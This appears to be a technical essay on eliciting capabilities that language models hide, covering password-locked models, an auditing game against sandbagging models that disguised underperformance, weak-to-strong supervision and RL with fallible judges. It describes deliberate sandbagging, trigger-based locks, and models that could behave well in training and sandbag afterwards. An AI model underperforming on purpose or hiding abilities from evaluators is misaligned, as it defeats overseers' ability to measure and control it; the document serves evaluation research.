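Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on four realistic tasks, using models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to law. In the critique task, the model explains what is wrong with faulty code.

| Task | Source of the demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Reached the password score? |
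|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-4 | One to a few | Nearly |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4 | One to a few | Nearly |
| MMLU | Answer key | A few hundred | Nearly |
| Critiques of code | Reference critiques | A few for most of the gain | No |

Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four, except on MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because its answers are single letters, which are less informative and easier to memorise than long answers. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, whereas a page of working shows the model what a serious attempt looks like.

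Critiques are the most instructive case. The experimenters counted a critique as correct if it was close enough in meaning to a reference critique, and they used those same references as demonstrations. The demonstrations were therefore perfect by the experiment's own measure, but the trained model still scored well below its score with the password, no matter how many it was trained on.

When the experimenters replaced the references with critiques written by their strong model, the score came very close to the ceiling. Those critiques were often wrong by the same measure, but they worked better for training because the locked model could imitate them, while it probably could not fit the references well. The strong model had learned to write critiques through RL, and its way of doing the task suited a model of that kind.

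The ideal demonstrations are samples of the model's own best work, but an evaluator has no such samples when the model is hiding that work.

Two further checks addressed the worry that a password is too artificial. In one, the experimenters replaced the password with a change in language and notation, so that the model did well on math problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation, or the reverse. A few examples were again enough to restore good performance.

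The other check concerned how the lock was installed. The experimenters had fine-tuned it into a model that already had the ability, and such changes can be shallow and easy to undo. So they trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task normally and were locked afterwards, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same level as those locked afterwards.

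Needing four demonstrations instead of one hardly matters, unless each would take an expert a month to write. The comparison was made only on the toy task, because repeating it with realistic models would have taken too much computing power.

The results from training on a single demonstration also depended on having an answer key. The experimenters trained the model on that demonstration for 256, 512 or 1,024 passes and used the key to keep whichever number gave the best average test score. An evaluator without a key would have to fix the number of passes in advance, perhaps from a rehearsal task, or let the committee choose the version it found most convincing. The single-demonstration results may therefore be somewhat better than an evaluator would get on a task that nobody can score.

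### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic published a harder test, in which the people doing the elicitation did not know which models were locked. Taylor and colleagues ran a trial game and a final game, each with five models. In each game, the red team locked two models and kept the other three benign, meaning that those three did not deliberately underperform.

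In the final game, the red team disguised underperformance much better. A model called Cedar, derived from a 70-billion-parameter model, underperformed on many tests by copying the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so its wrong answers looked like a weak model's genuine mistakes. A second locked model, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises. Its password was a two-space indent in the list of available tools, and it did worse with the usual four spaces. The red team also gave some models harmless habits, such as double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

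The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It classified only Oak correctly. It flagged all three benign models as likely sandbaggers and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The team then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. For each model and test, it took one transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solving a problem, trained the model on it for many passes, and kept the version whose score had risen most. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly identified it. The team also withdrew its accusation against one benign model, but ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag example. Training Oak on other tasks had not helped, so the team mistakenly cleared it. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly.

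The same method worked far better for elicitation. When the experimenters trained Oak on a capture-the-flag transcript after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single correct demonstration of the right task restored full performance in every sandbagging model they tried. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing underperformance by training on the test task before they try to establish whether it was deliberate.

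One reason the blue team did so badly is that benign models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. These gains are false positives for someone trying to catch sandbaggers, but they are useful to an evaluator who wants an upper bound on capability, because they show that the earlier scores were too low for some reason other than sandbagging. A model can therefore pass every check for sandbagging and still have an elicitation gap of 10 points.

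Not every gain reveals a hidden ability, though. After training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. A demonstration has to come from the same task as the test without giving away the solutions to the test problems.

Oak's result also exposes a problem with the yardstick. Its password raised its capture-the-flag score by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35, which gives

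$$R \approx \frac{35}{13} \approx 2.7.$$

Cedar, too, scored higher after training than with its password. A password can restore only what the red team taught the model to do when it saw the password, and Claude's transcript may also have taught Oak better ways to use its tools. Whatever the reason, Oak could score higher than it did with its password, so an evaluator who stopped after recovering 13 points would have reported complete success and missed another 22. A withheld-answer test can mislead an evaluator in the same way.

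### How far password-locked models resemble the real problem

A method that works on password-locked models is useful only if models that sandbag on their own respond to it similarly. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this question by adding a second kind of lock, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing to make the hidden ability harder to elicit. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal state while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning elicited hidden abilities in that study but steering did not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code generation. This supports the case for SFT, since it did well on a lock that Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried.

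Le and colleagues then showed that steering can work after all, and their explanation gives reason for caution about the earlier successes. They compared the internal states of password-locked models with and without the password and found a direction in which the two differ. Moving the locked state along that direction recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the state had moved more than halfway, then rose abruptly.

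If the lock is a switch, it's less surprising that one demonstration is enough, because the good behaviour is already complete inside the model and training only has to turn it on. A model that underperforms for a more complicated reason might need many more examples. Le and colleagues also found that the direction depends on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or RL, and their method failed entirely on circuit-broken models. Success against one kind of lock is therefore limited evidence about another.

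Methods of this kind don't need example answers, which makes them attractive for tasks without demonstrations. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a related approach, switching off a small share of the attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. This recovered some of the suppressed accuracy in four models instructed to answer wrongly, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But both methods start by comparing a model that is sandbagging with the same model doing its best. An evaluator who suspects a model of holding back on research plans can't make this comparison, because no plan is known to be the model's best.

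Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their models differ from the real problem because they trained each locked model directly on strong answers, which made good performance a ready alternative to the weak behaviour. A naturally hidden ability may be less prominent, and training may take longer to bring it out. For this reason, they consider their results less informative about unintentional elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

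A model with a trained-in lock is an imperfect stand-in even for a model that sandbags deliberately. The locked model follows a simple rule, whereas a scheming model would have to work out when to underperform and could change its approach. Taylor and colleagues think this reasoning could make a real sandbagger easier to catch, if the model writes it out, or harder to elicit, if the model adapts to what the evaluators are doing. A developer trying to deceive an outside auditor is a separate problem. Roger and Greenblatt think such a developer could probably rig the fine-tuning itself, and their experiments did not cover that case.

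In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) turn these complaints into requirements for a better stand-in. It should underperform only where its overseer would also fail, so that the underperformance is hard to notice. It should keep underperforming when someone tries to elicit the ability, because even a poor method can succeed against a weak lock. And it should show that it still has the ability, because a method can't be faulted for failing to elicit an ability the model lacks. They consider password-locked models too easy to unlock by further training, and they built a more resistant model for finding security flaws in code. All the training methods they compare use text from a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show how many correct demonstrations it would take to elicit the new model's ability.

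I would still expect a few good examples to go a long way.

Roger and Greenblatt think 100 optimal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap, even in a scheming model, for tasks as narrow as competition mathematics. They add that more capable models usually learn from fewer examples, which could make future sandbagging models easier to elicit than password-locked ones. But their estimate assumes optimal demonstrations, which nobody has for many important tasks.

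### Where demonstrations run out

In both sets of experiments, the demonstrations were easy to obtain because a stronger model or an answer key could supply them. GPT-4 wrote code and mathematics solutions for models with seven billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4 wrote transcripts for weaker models. A company testing its most capable model has no stronger model to supply demonstrations, so it has to rely on human experts or weaker models.

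Taylor and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be enough, although they did not test either. The first is that models that reason at length before they answer often get a distinctive style of reasoning from RL, and training them on another author's examples could disrupt it. A mathematician's solutions might teach such a model to write like a mathematician and to stop using the long, untidy working that made it good at mathematics. Its score could then fall after SFT even though every example was correct.

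An evaluator can limit the damage by keeping the higher of the scores from before and after training, since both are lower bounds on the ceiling. This prevents training from lowering the estimate, but it doesn't show what better-suited examples would have recovered. Expert iteration is a more direct remedy because it trains the model on its own best answers, which preserves its style, but it requires a reliable way to score those answers.

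The second reason is that open-ended work such as research may have no gold-standard answers. If an evaluator trains a model on a hundred ten-year plans written by experts and the committee finds the model's plans ordinary, it may be unable to write better ones, or it may have learned to imitate the ordinary plans it was shown.

Human demonstrations may not be good enough when a model is better at the task than any person. Giving people extra time can make up for some lack of skill, but it does not guarantee a demonstration that requires an idea no one has had. Training the model on the best human work may still raise its score, but the evaluator cannot assume that the score will reach the model's own limit, since it may stop at the limit of the people who wrote the examples.

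## Training on weak demonstrations

An evaluator who has only mediocre examples can still train a model on them, and the model may end up performing better than the examples. Suppose a model has already learned from thousands of strong chess games, and the evaluator trains it on an amateur's moves. The training may do little more than get the model to play chess, in which case it could beat the amateur, or it may teach the model to play like the amateur.

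*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's answers outperforms that supervisor. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024), a paper that OpenAI researchers first released in December 2023. They asked whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves. They could not test this directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

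### Performance gap recovered

The experiment takes three training runs:

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This model is the supervisor, and its score is $w$.
2. The supervisor answers a new set of questions, and the experimenters fine-tune a large model on those answers, mistakes included. The trained model's score is $t$.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, $c$, serves as the ceiling.

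The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from $w$ to $c$ that the weak answers closed:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{t - w}{c - w}.$$

A PGR of 1 means the weak answers worked as well as correct ones, a PGR of 0 means the trained model only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. The third run needs an answer key, so an evaluator can measure PGR only on a rehearsal task, as part of a withheld-answer test.

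Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and on *reward modelling*, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
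|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and largest model; often above 0.5 for the largest models | A confidence loss, to nearly 0.8 in the hardest case |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; up to 0.4 or more when the two models were close in size | Passing the answers through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, by 0.1 to 0.2 |

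The trained models did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, although the training rewarded them only for copying. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the supervisor doesn't have to teach it the task.

But the amount recovered varied a great deal. With the same supervisor, larger models recovered more of the gap on language questions and less of it on chess. Some large models even played chess worse after training by a much weaker supervisor than they had without that training. An evaluator therefore can't assume that weak answers will work better on a new, larger model than on the last one.

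### The confidence loss

The biggest improvement came from letting the model disagree with its supervisor. For a yes-or-no question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the probability that the strong model gives to "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's probability. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the strong model's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The *auxiliary confidence loss* trains the model towards a mixture of the two opinions:

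$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE (cross-entropy) measures how badly the model's probability fits the target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest models over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the model's own rounded answer is "no". At full weight, the target is $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.175$, so training now pushes the model towards "no".

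This method suits only some tasks. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which works for balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious equivalent for a task like writing a ten-year research plan. The method sometimes lowered performance, for example when the supervisor and the strong model were close in size. It also assumes that the model is trying its best when it answers confidently. If the model is sandbagging, the confidence loss could reinforce its deliberately bad answers.

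### Weak demonstrations and hidden abilities

The models in OpenAI's experiments had not been trained to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues tried weak demonstrations on their password-locked models, whose hidden ability they could measure by supplying the password. They used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, instead of GPT-4's. The trained models did better than Llama-7B, probably because its mistakes were too hard to copy exactly. But they scored lower than they did with the password, often much lower, however many demonstrations they were trained on. A single good solution had often been enough to elicit the hidden ability in code and mathematics, so the quality of the examples mattered much more than their number.

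In 2024, Anthropic tested whether its Claude 3 model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To elicit those abilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from evaluations of this kind. The result does not show that Anthropic underestimated Claude 3, since the earlier Claude's demonstrations may have worked better on Claude 3 than Llama-7B's did on the locked models. Anthropic would have needed a rehearsal to find out how much its method missed.

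Weak demonstrations may still help stop a model from underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the same weak source that the models were already imitating. The researchers expected no improvement, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) found a larger effect in models that researchers had trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive coding. SFT on weak demonstrations broke the sandbagging, and RL could then bring out the models' full performance. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research fellowship, SFT alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. A weak demonstration can get a model to make a real attempt, but it provides little information about the model's best attempt.

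The MATS abstract adds the condition that the model must not be able to tell training from deployment. If it can, it may do well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

### Turning PGR into a ceiling

If weak demonstrations usually recover a known share of the gap, an evaluator can work backwards from the trained model's score to its ceiling. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives

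$$c = w + \frac{t - w}{\mathrm{PGR}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the trained model scores 72%. The evaluator has no correct answers to train on, so they must estimate the performance gap recovered (PGR) from trial runs on other tasks.

| Assumed PGR | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 100% |

With a PGR of 0.8, the model has almost nothing left to show. With a PGR of 0.3, the same two scores are compatible with perfect performance, and there is no useful bound. The estimate also becomes more fragile as PGR falls: a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the ceiling by only about 2 points, but a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 raises it by 10. To claim that the ceiling is below a dangerous level $\tau$, the evaluator has to show that

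$$\mathrm{PGR} > \frac{t-w}{\tau-w}.$$

If $\tau$ is 85%, the PGR on the real task must exceed 0.48.

The formula also requires $w$ and $t$, and measuring them requires someone to mark answers on the real task. For a competition problem, an evaluator who has the answer key would do better to train with it. For the research plan, nobody can measure either score, only how well the plans impress the committee. The formula is most useful between these extremes, for instance when a laboratory can check a hundred of a model's predictions but not the thousands that training might require.

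A hundred answers is a small sample, though, and dividing by PGR magnifies the sampling error. Suppose the evaluator measured the 60% and the 72% on separate sets of 100 questions. Even if the evaluator knew that the PGR was exactly 0.5, the estimated ceiling of 84% would have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points in each direction.

### When the model copies its supervisor's mistakes

The calculation can badly underestimate the ceiling if the trained model copies its supervisor too closely. Suppose the trained model reaches 61% when the supervisor scores 60%, and the evaluator assumes a PGR of 0.5 from earlier rehearsals. The formula gives a ceiling of 62%, even if the model could reach 95% with correct answers. With perfect copying, $t = w$ and the formula returns the supervisor's score for any positive PGR, so the evaluator gets the most reassuring ceiling from the result that is least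 informative about the model.

SFT on weak demonstrations pushes the model to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that simple training on unlimited weak data should make the model imitate the supervisor perfectly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. A model hiding its ability could therefore perform at its supervisor's level, and the training would not discourage it.

The experiments showed early signs of this. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model, the model's score against the correct answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On language questions, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but Burns and colleagues could find that point only by using the correct answers. When they chose the stopping point using the weak answers, PGR was about 0.1 lower than at the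 best point.

An evaluator can partly check for copying without an answer key by counting how often the model and the supervisor agree. If the supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the model agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 20%. Agreement close to 100% suggests that the model's score after training is weak evidence about its ceiling. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the model may be wrong where it disagrees.

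Larger models agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. However, Burns and colleagues warn that a small language model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. Because future models will learn from human text, they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and may reproduce human mistakes much more easily. The pretraining data also probably contained many of the test tasks in some form. The first version of the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), concedes that this may have made the models' abilities artificially easy to elicit.

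Both problems would make the measured PGR too high, which would make the estimated ceiling too low. Burns and colleagues partly address the worry about pretraining data. They used an old image classifier to supervise a model that had learned from unlabeled images, so it could not have seen the task beforehand, and the PGR was still between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Carrying PGR from one task to another

Lang, Huang and Li (2026) published results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that can be used to test the inversion. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of yes-or-no questions. SciQ tests science knowledge, BoolQ asks about a short passage, and CosmosQA tests understanding of everyday situations.

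| Task | Supervisor | Trained on weak answers | Trained on correct answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

Suppose an evaluator had rehearsed on SciQ and wanted to estimate a ceiling for BoolQ. The formula gives $64.9 + 1.0/0.46 \approx 67\%$, but the model reached 89.9% when trained on correct answers. Using the lower PGR from CosmosQA gives about 70%, which is hardly better. All three tasks used the same models, training method and answer format, so this was an easier transfer than most evaluators would face.

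The confidence loss widened the spread. It raised PGR to 0.61 on SciQ but lowered it to −0.11 on BoolQ, where the trained model performed worse than its supervisor.

A better supervisor reduces the error in the estimated ceiling. When Lang and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 supervisor with a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters, the new supervisor scored 78.9% on BoolQ and the trained model scored 80.9%. With the PGR of 0.21 from the same pair on CosmosQA, the formula gives a ceiling of about 88%, which is less than 2 points too low. The estimate is closer mainly because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was smaller.

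In these tests, the supervisor had learned from questions like the ones it later answered. On a real task beyond human skill, the experts or older models that write the examples may face problems unlike any they have seen, which machine-learning researchers call a *distribution shift*. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare the supervisor to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had them label versions corrupted in 19 ways. In 11 of the 19 cases, the strong model trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor.

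An evaluator can notice when PGR is negative. If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained model scores 58% and the assumed PGR is 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 56%, which is below the 58% the model has already scored. But the evaluator gets no such warning when distribution shift reduces PGR from 0.5 to 0.1.

PGR also depends on who runs the training. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on one pair of models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days and reached 0.97. A rehearsal therefore measures the PGR of one method, and the evaluator has to use that method unchanged on the real task.

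The high figure may not carry over to tasks without an answer key, because the Claude copies could send their attempts to a server that scored them, and an evaluator could not offer that on such tasks. Anthropic says researchers now need measures that such agents can improve without overfitting. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

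The choice of starting point can also change the measured recovery. PGR counts everything above the supervisor's score, including what the strong model could already do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead measures improvement over the untrained strong model. In one of its comparisons on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained strong model 73.8%, the model trained on randomly chosen weak answers 74.7%, and the model trained on correct answers 81.2%. By this measure, the weak answers recovered 12% of the available improvement. The PGR from the same scores is 0.83, because the strong model already scored far above the supervisor before training. A rehearsal on a task the strong model already does well can therefore give a high PGR even when the weak answers contributed very little.

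### Choosing which weak answers to trust

Several recent methods try to improve the result by training on only some of the weak answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a *trust function*, to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether its answer is right. They train it on questions with known answers, then use it to select the most trustworthy answers to questions without known answers.

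In one test on general-knowledge questions, 98% of the answers it kept were correct. In the comparison above, training on the selected answers raised the strong model to 80.9%, almost the same as training on correct answers. Across eight such pairs of models, five showed no detectable difference between training on selected answers and training on correct ones, and in one pair the selected answers worked significantly better.

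That last result means that $c$ is not always a true ceiling, just as Oak's score with its password is not always one in the auditing game. Even if the PGR transfers perfectly, it could therefore give an estimate that the model might exceed.

The selective method of Lang and colleagues chooses training answers based on whether the strong model knows the answer, rather than whether the supervisor does. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is high, they train the model on its own answer. Otherwise, they use the supervisor's answer, adjusted towards the answers to similar questions. With the GPT-2 supervisor, this method gave the best results they report on all three tasks, but the PGR still ranged from 0.15 on BoolQ to 0.65 on SciQ.

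RAVEN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, combines several supervisors. It first trains the strong model on examples where all the supervisors agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without access to correct answers, and on unfamiliar data it beat the alternatives by more than 30%. *DC-W2S* (2026) tries to select the most useful part of a noisy set of labels for biological reasoning.

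These methods improve weak supervision, but they have requirements that the hardest tasks don't meet. The trust functions and the estimates of what a model knows both need a source of questions with known answers. Trust functions transferred between multiple-choice tests, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. RAVEN needs supervisors who make different mistakes. If all the scientists writing example research plans share a mistaken theory of the disease, their agreement will make the mistake look like the safest thing to learn from.

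### Whether theory bounds the gap or the gain

In principle, a mathematical proof of how much a model must have recovered from weak answers could replace the rehearsals. Existing theory mostly concerns the *gain*, or how far the trained model surpasses its supervisor. But an upper bound requires knowing the *gap*, or how far the model still falls short of what it could do if trained on correct answers.

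Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out both for a simplified model whose training is linear, with performance measured by squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the trained model is able to copy and a part $e_\perp$ that it cannot represent and so filters out. Let $A$ be the error the model would still make after training on correct answers. In the simplest case,

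$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{trained model's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2.$$

Subtracting gives

$$\text{gain} = \|e_\perp\|^2 - A, \qquad \text{gap} = \|e_\parallel\|^2.$$

The gain depends on the supervisor's mistakes that the model filtered out, and the gap consists of the mistakes that it copied. An evaluator who grades the trained model's answers measures only the sum $A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$. If the sum is 4, $A$ may be 4, with nothing left to elicit, or $A$ may be 1, with three-quarters of the model's error copied from the supervisor.

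If $A = 0$, the evaluator can calculate the gain without any correct answers, because the gain equals the *misfit*, the squared distance between the trained model's answers and the supervisor's. But $A = 0$ means that the model would be perfect after training on correct answers, which assumes what the evaluator wanted to find out.

Without that assumption, even the gain can be impossible to determine. Li and Cai describe two worlds in which the questions, the supervisor's answers and the trained model's answers are all identical, and only the correct answers differ. The errors work out as follows:

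| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Trained model's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error after training on correct answers ($A$) | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Gap | 3.25 | 7.25 |

Training on the weak answers makes the model worse in World 1 and better in World 2. Without correct answers, no procedure can do better than a coin toss, in the worst case, at telling which of these happened. Li and Cai show that a modest number of correct answers can be enough to determine whether training helped and which supervisors to use. They also point out that beating a supervisor does not imply matching a model trained on correct answers, or vice versa.

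The researchers' equations assume linear training, and they say that ordinary fine-tuning of a large model breaks this assumption. An evaluator therefore could not use the equations to calculate the gap for a real language model. The equations do show why a large gain is poor evidence of a small gap, because in World 2 the model improves on its supervisor and still has the larger gap.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) does reach a result about the gap, but it is unfavorable for an evaluator. In its framework, a model has learned several ways of responding, and the new task requires a different mixture of them. The paper proves that training on weak answers is *inconsistent*, meaning that the model does not converge on the right responses even with unlimited data. The remaining error depends on the biases of both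 the original model and the supervisor. This fits the Llama-7B experiments, in which more demonstrations did not close the gap.

The same problem affects *label refinement*, in which the strong model sees the weak answers and writes improved ones to train on. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that converges, but warn that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the remaining error, but the evaluator needs an upper bound.

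*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) comes closer to providing one. It analyses a strong model that already contains the features a task needs, and shows that relatively few weak labels can bring them out. Under its assumptions, training can reduce the error to a limit set by the largest of three quantities. Two measure the supervisor's error, and the third measures how much of the strong model's output concerns unrelated tasks.

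An evaluator can use this to bound the gap if they can show that the assumptions hold and that all three quantities are small. For the ten-year research plan, they would need to know how far the scientists' example plans are from the right ones.

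## Rewards without an answer key

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need demonstrations, so an evaluator who has only poor ones may elicit more of a model's ability with RL, as long as the scores reflect how good the answers are. An answer key or a proof checker gives the most reliable scores. Without one, experts can grade the answers, a weaker model can grade them against a written list of criteria (a rubric), or the evaluator can reward answers for agreeing with other answers from the model being trained.

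| What the reward rests on | If the score rises | If the score stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| An exact check | The model gives more correct answers, unless it has found a gap in the check | The model has no more to give, or it never wrote a correct answer for training to reinforce |
| Expert judgement | Experts like the answers more | The answers are no better, or the experts can't see the improvement |
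| A weaker judge with a rubric | The answers suit the rubric, or the judge's weaknesses, better | The answers are no better, or the judge can't tell good ones from excellent ones |
| The model's own consistency | The answers agree with each other more | The answers already agreed, whether or not they are true |

### RL with an exact check

Greenblatt and colleagues tried RL on their password-locked models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two methods that worked were expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on the best of its own answers, and iterated *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In each of twelve rounds of DPO, the model wrote two answers to each of about 1,100 problems. Where one answer was right and the other wrong, training made the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.

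The results depended heavily on how well the locked model performed before RL began. Greenblatt and colleagues varied the weak model that the locked one imitated, and in one case used random text instead. On code and critiques, both methods recovered most of the hidden performance when the imitated model was good enough. They recovered less on competition mathematics when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at it. When the locked model imitated random text, RL recovered nothing, although the password still unlocked the ability.

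A short calculation shows why. If each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer among $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Expert iteration used 50 rounds of 640 answers, or 32,000 in all.

| Probability that an answer is correct | Chance of at least one correct answer in 32,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27% |
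| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |

If each answer has a one-in-a-million probability $p$ of being correct, the evaluator would need about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct one. This treats $p$ as fixed, which is roughly right before the first success because training has no correct answer to reinforce. Even the first success may not help much, because expert iteration keeps the best 64 answers in each round and breaks ties at random. A round with one correct answer therefore trains the model on that answer and 63 wrong ones.

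After 32,000 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about one in 10,000, but we don't know how well it could do after seeing one good example. A model might also withhold good answers during training, in which case more samples would not help.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that RL may work less well on naturally hidden abilities, because their locked models made real attempts that RL could build on. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can provide a similar starting point. In their experiments, SFT on mediocre demonstrations followed by RL often reached high performance in fewer steps than RL alone. For the unproved theorem, an evaluator might first train the model on proofs of related theorems, then use the proof checker for RL.

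Exact checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which makes a model look weaker than it is. For example, a checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

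Software tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from a well-known coding benchmark, an attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. A proof checker is stricter, but it verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translates an unproved theorem into formal language carelessly, the model can earn full reward for proving something trivial.

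### Expert judgement and its cost

Experts can score answers that no program can check, but RL needs many scores. A scientist who spent an hour on each research plan would need about 16 years of full-time work to grade 32,000 of them.

The experts may also reward persuasiveness instead of accuracy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Similarly, a confident summary or a reference to a fashionable method could mislead the committee that grades research plans.

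Experts are slow, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. This is faster, but the model may be easier to fool than the experts.

### When training favours wrong answers

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 95% of persuasive wrong ones. It looks generous but not absurd. Now suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and the other half are persuasive and wrong, and that in each round the evaluator trains the model to reproduce the mixture of answers that passed. The ratio of correct to wrong answers changes by a factor of

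$$\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.947$$

each round. After 50 rounds, only about 6% of the answers are correct. Over the same period, the share that the judge passes rises from 92.5% to 94.7%, so an evaluator who watched only the judge's scores would think that training was working.

If a judge accepts wrong answers, its score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the best performance the model can reach. In the example, the model performed best at the start.

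Gupta and Joshi summarise a judge's reliability with the number

$$J = \text{share of correct answers passed} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}.$$

Here $J = 0.90 - 0.95 = -0.05$. If the judge's errors are random, theory predicts that a model will learn the task when $J$ is positive, drift when it is zero and get worse when it is negative. Results from experiments on writing code matched this prediction.

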